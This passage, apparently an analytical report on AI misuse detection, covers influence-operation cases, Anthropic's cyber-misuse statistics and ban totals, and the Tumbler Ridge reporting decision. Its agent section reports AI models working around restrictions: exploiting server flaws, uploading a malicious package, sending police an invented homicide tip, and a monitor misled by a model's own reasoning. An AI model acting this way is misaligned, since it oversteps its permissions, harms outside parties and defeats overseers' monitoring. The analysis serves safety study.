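| A fake obituary and gravestone photos for the dissident Jie Lijian | A Voice of America article from 2023 about the same false rumour |
| Fake Bluesky accounts posing as dissidents | Five accounts imitating the dissident Hui Bo, all dating from December 5, 2024 |
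| Operators posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | Nothing, since this happened offline |

The hashtag is the strongest match because it was so rare that someone with no connection to the campaign was unlikely to know about it. The timing also fits, since many of the accounts that used it dated from late October. One X account used the hashtag in November. Its only earlier activity was in January, when it insulted Li Ying and the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders. The user's reports named both as targets. The obituary is weaker evidence, because anyone who had read the news in 2023 could have described it.

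The campaign seems to have reached almost nobody. No video on one of its YouTube channels had more than four views by late November, and its most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The user reported that social media companies had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so the investigators probably saw only part of it. But the user also reported that, of more than 50,000 posts the wider effort made on Western platforms, fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments.

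### Whether the refusal started the investigation

OpenAI has not said whether the refusal alerted it to this user. Its February report describes the user's requests and the ban, but not how investigators found the account. Lyngaas, in *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, reports only that OpenAI banned the user after discovering the activity.

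The dates also do not show whether the refusal prompted the investigation. OpenAI recorded view counts and account statuses in late November, so its investigators were working on the case within about six weeks of the refusal. But the status reports were at least as suspicious and could have prompted the investigation instead.

In a public discussion that OpenAI (2026) posted in June, its principal investigator Ben Nimmo said his team's job is to catch what the company's other systems have missed. The team looks at signs such as the language a user writes in and the user's time zone, and AI agents search the data for accounts that fit known patterns. Nimmo did not mention refusals among these signs, though he was deliberately vague about methods.

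Investigations can also begin outside a developer's records. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and open sources among the origins of its cases. Nimmo told EUvsDisinfo that a Russian operation accidentally exposed itself in early 2024 by posting on Telegram ChatGPT's refusal to write as a fictitious 57-year-old man.

The Takaichi case therefore shows that a refused request can appear alongside very revealing ones, but it is not evidence that searching refusals finds influence operations. If developers stated what prompted each investigation, outsiders could judge how often a block was the first clue.

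### What a single case can establish

Doctors publish case reports, which describe one patient, and case series, which describe several similar patients. Neither has a comparison group or shows how often a reaction occurs, but a few well-described patients can be enough to establish a new drug reaction. In 1961, doctors in Australia and Germany linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Even a small group of affected babies whose mothers had taken the same drug was hard to dismiss as chance, because these malformations were normally very rare, unlike a common symptom such as headache.

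The rare hashtag works in much the same way, as does the test of stopping a drug to see whether the symptoms go away. In 2024, OpenAI banned a customer that appeared to be using its models to run hundreds of social media accounts. Nimmo said the whole operation then went offline for about ten weeks, which is good evidence that it depended on the model. The campaign against Takaichi evidently didn't depend on ChatGPT, since it went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help.

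OpenAI's case shows that someone with apparent links to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to document covert campaigns, and that one of those campaigns went ahead despite a refusal. We don't know from this case how many other officials do the same. A statistical test on block categories would almost certainly have missed this user, since even the test applied to rifabutin required at least three reports, and this user had one refusal.

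Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes another case of this kind. A group that Anthropic connects to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware and, if so, rewrite the malware until it went undetected. One instance is enough for defenders to start preparing for this tactic. But Anthropic states that it picked the most notable and novel cases, so readers can't reliably estimate from them what share of misuse is Russian or involves malware.

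### How Anthropic chose and coded 832 accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had identified them. Anthropic investigated and banned more accounts that year, but the study includes only those with enough detail to classify, so shares calculated from this sample may not hold for all the banned accounts.

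For each account, Anthropic summarized the activity, extracted the techniques described in the summary, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of the methods attackers use. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. It adds the ratings because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who built working malware but had no known victim. The score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

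The study includes only accounts with enough detail for Anthropic to classify, so it probably leaves out people who asked one harmful question, got a refusal and left. About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, where a user may work through an attack step by step and leave a long record. That share may be high partly because such accounts are easier to classify.

Every observation fitted one of the catalogue's categories, but no category covered the most dangerous behaviour, in which an AI agent chained techniques together and decided what to do next. The study's highest-scoring user, with 100 points, ran a spying campaign in which Claude Code carried out much of the attack on its own. That user used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many, and investigators could recognise the agent's role only by reading the case.

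TechTarget reports that in related work by Verizon and Anthropic, fewer than 2.5% of AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. This suggests that attackers mostly use AI for familiar methods. But an AI agent that combines ten familiar methods in a new way would count as ten familiar actions, so the low percentage is weak evidence that nothing new is happening.

### Malware writing and movement inside networks

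Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network.

Both numbers are useful as minimums. At least 560 accounts sought help with malware during the year, and at least 54 used Claude to move through a network, which shows that the second kind of misuse was not confined to one famous case.

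The percentages are much harder to interpret. They do not mean that two-thirds of malicious hackers who use Claude write malware, and they do not measure the share of all Claude users who do. Malware may be common in the study partly because it is easy to recognise. A phishing email can look like ordinary marketing, and someone moving through a network can look like a security tester with the owner's permission. If investigators miss these activities more often than malware, the true shares for these activities are higher than the study's figures.

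Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk user. But they also list it among the activities weighted most heavily in their scoring, so part of the difference may result from that weighting.

### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. This rise is very unlikely to be due to chance, since it is more than six times its standard error if the halves had about the same number of accounts.

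A more serious possibility is that investigators are finding different things, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. In the following example, the true number of malicious accounts stays the same, but investigators get better at finding and documenting the riskier ones.

| Accounts (all invented) | Low risk | Medium or higher | Share medium or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
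| True number in each half | 2,000 | 1,000 | 33% |
| In the study, first half | 200 | 100 | 33% |
| In the study, second half | 200 | 250 | 56% |

The study includes 10% of both groups in the first half, but 10% of the low-risk accounts and 25% of the others in the second. This change distorts the ratio between the groups, and uneven gaps in a block log distort ratios in the same way.

The odds in Anthropic's study rose from about 0.50 to 1.28. Selection alone could explain this only if a riskier account's chance of being included, relative to a low-risk account's, rose about 2.5-fold in half a year. That is a large change, but it is possible for a team that was actively looking for dangerous users and improving its tools.

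Changes in the model may also have raised the scores. The score includes the model's contribution, so a user who made the same requests of a more capable version of Claude could receive a higher score. The danger would then have increased even though the users had not changed.

Guru and colleagues argue that behaviour really changed. Searching for user accounts on a compromised system became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while the technique family that includes malware writing fell by 12%. This pattern could reflect a shift from preparing attacks to carrying them out, or selection by a detector aimed at live attacks. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, which is some evidence that investigators were not simply recording more detail.

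Some real increase in risk seems likely, but the study gives no way to estimate its size. Anthropic could estimate it better by checking which second-half accounts its first-half detectors would have caught, and comparing only those accounts to the first-half group. The study's other main claim, that the number of people using AI for cyberattacks is growing, has less support, because a set of accounts chosen for their detail cannot be used to count attackers.

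### Why ban totals rise and fall

The 832 accounts are a tiny fraction of those Anthropic bans. The newest total, for January to June 2026, is in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), updated in July. Earlier totals are in the January 2026 and August 2025 versions of the same document and in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals |
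|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

Bans fell by more than a third in early 2025 and rose almost eightfold in early 2026. Misuse probably did not fall and rise by as much. Anthropic does not explain the increase, but several things besides misuse could have contributed to it.

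Growth in users may explain part of the rise in bans. Claude's paid subscribers more than doubled in 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth* (2026), which cites an analysis of US card payments. If the total number of accounts had also doubled, bans per account would still have risen about fourfold.

The grounds for a ban may also have changed. In August 2025, Anthropic mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy. By January 2026, it also listed violations of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. The total can therefore include people who used Claude harmlessly but in an unsupported country. It is unclear whether Anthropic left such bans out of the earlier figures or only described them differently.

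Bans can also lead to more bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that resell access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. If a network that size kept replacing its accounts, it could add far more than 20,000 bans to the six-month total of 11.4 million. The total is therefore a poor guide to the number of people involved.

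Some bans are mistakes. In early 2026, Anthropic tightened its checks on outside software that posed as Claude Code, and its abuse filters banned some users in error, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* reports. Anthropic said it was reversing those bans.

Anthropic's reports of child sexual abuse material to the US clearinghouse are a clearer example of a count that changed along with the detection method. The reports rose from 613 in the first half of 2025 to 5,005 in the second. For the first period, Anthropic described only matching uploads against known images, and for the second it also mentioned classifiers. By early 2026, a classifier for previously unknown images accounted for 2,018 reports, which matching alone would have missed.

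Reversals rose from 1,700 to 42,000 in early 2026, growing much faster than bans. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. The 42,000 reversals are 0.4% of all bans, but that figure leaves out any mistaken bans that nobody appealed, and there were only 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. The real number is probably much lower, since innocent users have more reason to appeal, but Anthropic would have to review a random sample of unappealed bans to find out.

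## Agents that work around restrictions: what denied actions reveal about model failures

Threat reports and ban totals are about users. When a model works as an agent with software tools, the developer also has to monitor the model, because it may do something harmful that nobody asked for. Agents often run into restrictions, such as when a website blocks them, a login fails, or a permission rule stops a command. Each of these can leave a record of a denied action.

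Most denials are routine. A coding agent that tries to open a file it doesn't have permission to read may simply have guessed the wrong folder. The agent's next step is much more informative. It might tell the user about the problem, try something it is allowed to do, or look for a way past the restriction.

### What Anthropic reported in October

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic described a number of cases in which Claude took the last of these options. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers tests of Claude and the company's own use of it, and sorts the conduct into four categories:

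- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting at data that a website had restricted, for instance to people who pay
- getting around limits in the tool Claude uses to fetch web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company classes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Anthropic is changing Claude's training to make this less likely.

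Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than four earlier incidents, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. That is a fair judgement of the harm, but the underlying tendency looks similar. In a September assessment of the break-ins, Anthropic named recklessness as one of two recurring problems, describing it as a propensity to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm.

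The worst of the four incidents involved Claude Mythos 5. The model tried to get a phone number but could not pay for one, so it found another way to get the account it needed. It then uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. A failed payment would not stand out in a list of denied actions, so a reviewer would have to see what followed to recognize it as alarming.

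### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

At about 11:30 p.m. on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented eyewitness account to the Philadelphia Police Department's website for tips on unsolved murders, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and perform them, and one of the pages was about a real homicide and had a tip form.

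Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of the killer. Claude's instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, the use of personal data and destructive submissions, but not form submissions in general.

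Novaknown reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28. The tip had therefore gone unnoticed for 72 days. The company told the police nine days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

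The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Fortune reports that the department also said unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

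Unlike in the other cases, nothing blocked Claude, as far as the published accounts show. The instructions left a gap and the form accepted the message, so even a perfect log of denied actions would have had no entry. The only safeguard that worked was the spam marking on the police website, and the police had no reason to suspect that the message came from an AI company's test. To catch this kind of failure, a developer would also have to log certain actions that succeed, such as sending a form to an outside organisation.

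### Joining the denial to what follows

Restrictions differ in how much of a trace they leave.

| What should stop the agent | What the developer is likely to have on record |
|---|---|
| A permission rule or blocking classifier | A labelled denial, with the attempted action |
| A limit in one of the agent's tools | An error message from the tool |
| An outside website that rejects a login or asks for payment | The website's reply, stored as ordinary text |
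| An instruction in the prompt | No denial if the agent ignores it |

Only the cases in the first row are certain to appear in a search for blocks. To find those in the second and third, a program would have to recognise the error message or web page as a denial. To find those in the fourth, a reviewer has to compare the agent's actions with its instructions, so the record needs to include the instructions.

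A hypothetical example shows why a denial is uninformative on its own. A developer gives an older and a newer model the same kinds of task and, after each denied action, tracks what the model does until the task ends.

| All figures invented | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Denied actions | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Agent stopped or asked for help | 5,600 | 1,300 |
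| Agent used a permitted alternative | 2,360 | 540 |
| Agent worked around the restriction | 40 | 160 |
| Workarounds per 1,000 denials | 5 | 80 |

The newer model works around restrictions four times as often per task as the older one, and 16 times as often per denial. It also has only a quarter as many denied actions per task, so counting denials alone would make it look better behaved. The per-task rate is the better guide to how much trouble the model will cause, and the per-denial rate to how it responds to being blocked. Neither can be calculated if logging stops at the denial, because the entry would be the same whether the model stopped, used an alternative or worked around the restriction. A successful workaround also ends in an action that wasn't denied, so the most serious step is the most likely to be missing from a log of denials.

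Joining records by task, including those of any helper agents, is a safer way to follow an agent after a denial than keeping a fixed number of steps. The runs in the four break-ins each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the relevant step could come long after the denial. An agent may also hand part of its work to another agent.

Telling a permitted alternative from a workaround also takes judgement. An agent that is denied access to a paid database can reasonably look for the same facts on a free public website, but not exploit a flaw in the database's website to get them. In one of the break-ins, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. A reviewer can spot such a mistake only by knowing what the agent had permission to do.

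### When the block ends the task

Anthropic now stops the agent altogether in serious cases. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, its August 31 post, describes a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and for attempts to escape a testing environment or probe it aggressively. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is the right response to a possible break-in, but because the task ends there, the developer doesn't learn whether the agent would have given up after being blocked.

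The developer can recover some of this information by replaying the task. In its study of the break-ins, Anthropic restarted models from chosen points in the transcripts, which are the full records of a model's reasoning and actions, and sometimes changed the evidence in front of them. The three models it studied responded differently:

- An internal research model had stopped its attack once it realised the target was real. In most replays it carried on, so the original outcome may have been luck.
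- Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when the transcript contained clues that nobody had authorised it.
- Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour when the evidence that it was on the real internet became clearer. It stood down only when that evidence was unambiguous.

The original transcripts could not have distinguished these cases as clearly. An agent that misunderstands its permissions might need clearer instructions, while one that continues despite good evidence of danger needs different training or a firmer block. The first result also shows that one well-behaved run does not prove the model will stop next time.

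Replays take place in a simulation, and a model may act differently if it recognises this. When Anthropic tested newer models in a copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is rightly cautious about applying those results to the real world.

### Searching the transcripts

If the denials don't record the failures, someone has to search the transcripts, and that search can miss incidents if it leaves some transcripts out. This happened when Anthropic looked for the break-ins. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. To do this quickly, it had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for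 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks. The missing set contained the fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and kept 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is much stronger evidence than the first scan, but the filter could miss an incident that left none of the expected signs, and Claude could misjudge the transcripts it reviewed.

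Anthropic published these figures on September 9 and found the Philadelphia tip 19 days later. Either the wide search did not include that transcript, or it missed the tip, or the reviewing model rated the tip less severe than a break-in. The last would be reasonable, and it would explain how a search of hundreds of millions of records can be reassuring about one kind of failure but nearly useless for detecting another.

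Anthropic also checked whether its current safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, and the classifiers that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. These are good results, but three incidents are a very small test, and Anthropic had already studied them when it ran the check.

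A different kind of monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the event to look for sabotage or extreme recklessness, failed on the most serious case. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. A monitor that reads the agent's explanation can therefore repeat the agent's mistake.

Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests a partial remedy. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the tool call results one at a time, without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. A developer could likewise have one monitor read only the actions, denials and tool results and another read the whole transcript, then send any disagreements to a person.

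### METR's review of the risk claims

The argument about whether Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe depends partly on how well monitoring works. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers misalignment, meaning that a model acts in ways its developer did not intend and would not approve of. The report covers the period to July 15, three days before the false tip. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

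The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from misalignment it already knows about is low, and that undiscovered severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the known kinds of misalignment. Monitoring and blocking mostly support this last claim.

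In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

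The two organisations agree on the rating but disagree about what justifies it. This disagreement will matter more as models improve. If the risk is low because models have limited capability, the argument for the rating weakens with each stronger model, whereas effective monitoring could still protect against a more capable one.

The autumn's disclosures mostly support METR's doubts about detection. Anthropic's first scan missed a break-in, one of its monitors would have missed the worst incident, and a false police tip sat in its logs for ten weeks. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. A system designed to catch attempted catastrophes could still do so even if it overlooked a false tip. The monitor misled by Mythos 5's reasoning is more troubling, because it was meant to detect exactly that kind of reckless behaviour.

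The review also has limits, since Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change any conclusions. Reviewers who work from a company's account can find gaps in its reasoning, but they can hardly find incidents that its monitoring missed. METR's separate investigation of the four break-ins should have a better chance of finding such incidents, because the agreement gives METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

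### Intercepted errors in hospitals

Hospitals have long counted errors that somebody caught in time. A widely used American index of medication errors has nine categories. Category A covers situations that could lead to an error, and category B covers errors that did not reach the patient. Errors in C and D reached the patient without causing harm, those in E to H caused harm, and those in I contributed to a death. Hospitals can therefore study near misses without counting them as injuries.

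The same scale would suit agents. A harmful action that a classifier stopped would belong in B, and a workaround that reached an outside system without damaging it would go in C or D. The Philadelphia tip would fall between B and C, because it reached the police department's records but not its investigators.

Near misses give a skewed picture of where errors happen, because an error can only be intercepted if someone checks for it. In a 1995 study of two Boston hospitals by Bates and colleagues, staff intercepted 48% of the serious errors made when doctors ordered a drug, but none of those made when nurses gave it. Pharmacists and nurses can both catch a bad prescription, but nobody checks the nurse's work before the patient gets the drug. A hospital that looked only at its intercepted errors would conclude that nearly all its problems were with prescribing. The form on the police website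 similarly had no check between the agent's decision and the outside world.

Whether near misses predict harm depends on what one wants to predict. Their number can't simply be converted into an expected number of injuries. In 1931, Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that for every major injury in industry there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers took this to mean that reducing the small events would reduce the serious ones in proportion, but later studies found very different ratios in different industries.

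The idea that near misses and injuries have similar causes has better support. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) compared them on British railways and found that only three of 21 types of cause differed significantly in how often they contributed to near misses, damage and injuries. Hospital incident counts are less useful as a forecast. Hutchinson and colleagues (2009) found no clear relationship between how many incidents English hospitals reported and their death rates, but hospitals with a better reporting culture did report more. A rise in reported near misses may therefore mean only that staff have become more willing to report them.

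Automatic logging removes that source of variation for agents, but it doesn't show that a model with more workarounds will cause more serious harm. Anthropic's replication offers a hint of such a link. Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. However, Anthropic built the test from incidents that included Mythos 5's own, so that model could be expected to do worst. A fairer test would record how often several models work around minor restrictions, then check whether the models that do so most often also cause the most serious incidents later.

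Hospital staff also work around safeguards. Koppel and colleagues (2008) studied nurses who had to scan barcodes before giving drugs, and found 15 kinds of workaround with 31 causes, including smudged barcodes, missing wristbands and flat batteries. Many of the nurses were trying to care for patients despite equipment that didn't work. If many agents get past the same restriction, the developer should check whether the restriction is blocking legitimate work. Fixing a faulty restriction would reduce workarounds, but an agent that encounters one should still stop and ask.

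## Tumbler Ridge: a flagged account and the decision to report it

The false police tip went unnoticed in Anthropic's logs for ten weeks. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's systems flagged the future attacker's account eight months before the attack, and staff read the conversations that same month. People have since disagreed mostly about what OpenAI should have done next.

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students, an educational assistant, and herself at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). About two dozen other people were injured.

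She had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the company's response in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, and some recommended contacting the police, but company leaders decided against it, according to The Next Web (2026).

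The attacker then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her. The company found the second account only after the attack, when her name became public, and then passed it to the police.

### Why OpenAI judged the threshold unmet

The law professor Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, quotes OpenAI's standard for contacting the police, which was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary wrote that, from what the company could see in June 2025, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". A plan is harder to find than a risk, because someone can be dangerous without writing down a plan. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible to allow for users who never mention the target, means or timing of an attack, so the reviewers had probably looked for these details and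 not found enough of them. O'Leary said that OpenAI would refer the same account under the new criteria.

The word "imminent" may have mattered even more. The attack came eight months later, so even a reviewer who knew its date could have decided in June that the rule did not apply. OpenAI's staff may have applied the rule correctly, in which case the rule itself was flawed.

It is also unclear when the rule changed. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months" before her letter of February 26. Global News asked for the exact date and got no answer. If the new criteria took effect before February 10, OpenAI already had an account that met them and had not gone back to check. Reviewing old violence-related bans under a new rule is much like running a new filter on stored traffic, but takes far less work.

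The plaintiffs and OpenAI also disagree about who made the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes complaints alleging that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). According to the complaints, the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations, overruled them. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believe it but cannot yet prove it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision and said the investigators report to Kwon. The Journal's reporting supports the plaintiffs' claim that some reviewers wanted to contact the police, but it does not establish who overruled them or why.

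### What should follow a flag

Drug regulators divide the work after detection into stages. The table compares them with what OpenAI did.

| Stage | In drug safety | The account flagged in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Check that the reports contain enough evidence to justify a closer look | Reviewers read the conversations and found a violation |
| Prioritisation | Decide how urgent the matter is, given the possible harm | About a dozen employees became involved |
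| Assessment | Judge whether the drug probably caused the reaction | OpenAI found no credible and imminent planning |
| Action | Change the dose, add a warning or withdraw the drug | OpenAI banned the account |
| Communication | Tell doctors and patients | OpenAI did not tell the police until after the attack |

Each stage needs an owner and a time limit, or a signal can go unaddressed for months while everyone assumes someone else is handling it. In the European Union, a company has 15 days to report a serious suspected reaction. After someone validates a signal and enters it in the EU's tracking system, a designated assessor has 30 days to confirm it. An expert committee then sets the priority and the timetable. If a problem may need urgent action, the company must alert regulators within three working days.

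OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes similar stages. Trained staff review what the automated systems flag, a small share of cases gets a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk. But the post sets no deadlines and does not identify who makes the final decision. A named decision-maker and a written record of the decision would have made the argument about Lehane much easier to settle. Deadlines would have to be far shorter than in drug safety, probably hours for a possible attack.

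The comparison also shows a weakness in relying on bans. Withdrawing a drug removes the hazard, but banning a ChatGPT user removes only one tool and leaves the person's intentions and access to weapons unchanged. The company can also lose track of the user, as happened here when she returned under a second account. A ban is usually enough for a spammer, but when a user may be planning violence, the company should decide on the ban and the referral together.

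### One urgent case and a pattern across many

A drug company has to report a single serious reaction within days, while regulators may take months to study a drug and reaction that appear together unusually often. AI developers also need a fast process for single serious cases and a slower one for patterns across many cases.

A PRR would not have picked out this user or the one who planned the campaign against Takaichi, so the developer has to judge an individual threat by what the person wrote. A pattern can only show that a model, a filter or a rule needs to change, and doesn't identify anyone to report to the police.

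The case raises questions that can only be answered with data from many cases, such as how many people banned for violence open new accounts, or how many old flags would meet the new criteria. In March, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to Osman (2026). Solomon said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told him this was already under way. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm that the company would apply its new standards to old cases. The number of old flags that OpenAI would now refer is worth publishing because it would show whether cases like the Tumbler Ridge account are rare or common.

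### The base-rate problem

Very few people plan mass violence, so even an accurate filter mostly flags people who aren't planning any. In an invented example, suppose one user in ten million is planning an attack, and a filter flags 90% of these users and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else. Out of a billion users, it flags 90 of the 100 who are planning an attack and about 100,000 who aren't, so only about one in 1,100 flagged users is planning an attack.

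The calculation is easier with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the filter flags an attacker than anyone else, here 0.9 / 0.0001, or 9,000. A flag therefore raises the odds that a user is an attacker from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 1,100. Because the starting odds were so low, a flag alone still cannot justify calling the police.

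If human reviewers forward 80% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms, the odds that a flagged case is real rise by another factor of 40. If a deeper investigation then keeps 75% of the remaining real cases and 5% of the remaining false alarms, the odds rise by a further factor of 15.

| Stage (all figures invented) | Planning an attack | Not planning one | Share planning an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
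| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by the filter | 90 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Passed on by reviewers | 72 | 2,000 | 1 in 29 |
| Left after deeper investigation | 54 | 100 | 1 in 3 |

If those are a year's flags and each takes ten minutes to review, the first review needs about 17,000 hours, or roughly nine full-time staff. Human review is therefore affordable even when more than 99.9% of flags are false alarms. Missed cases are a more serious problem, because each stage loses some and the system ends up missing 46 of the 100 attackers. With so few attackers, the developer could hardly check the 90% figure by sampling traffic.

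The odds improve this much only if each stage adds new evidence. A reviewer who reads the same few messages as the filter, and reacts to the same words, adds little. OpenAI's reviewers also look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, which should help. The police may have evidence that no AI company can see. Israel National News reports that local police had visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. If that is right, nobody could combine this history with the conversations OpenAI held before the attack took place.

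One in 1,100 is also the wrong figure for judging OpenAI's decision. By the time a dozen employees were discussing this account, the automated filter had flagged it and a first human review had escalated it. The relevant figure is the share of accounts reaching that stage whose users go on to attack someone. Outsiders cannot estimate that share without knowing how many other accounts got that far.

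### For and against a lower threshold

In the invented example, a company that contacts the police after the first human review, without waiting for the deeper investigation, reports 18 more attackers and 1,900 more people who were not planning anything, or about 106 for each extra attacker. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the police do with a report and how often a report prevents an attack. Checking existing records is a small intrusion, but sending armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel could end very badly. If the police could stop one attacker in five, there would be over 500 mistaken reports for each attack prevented.

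The main argument for reporting earlier is that the conversations may be the only warning, and the harm is irreversible. Eight months would have given the police time to make inquiries, although nobody can know whether that would have prevented the attack. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told NPR that the only people examining these safety systems are those who make money from them. His point supports independent rules, wherever the threshold for reporting is set. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. The company would then have less control over the decision, but more people would read private messages.

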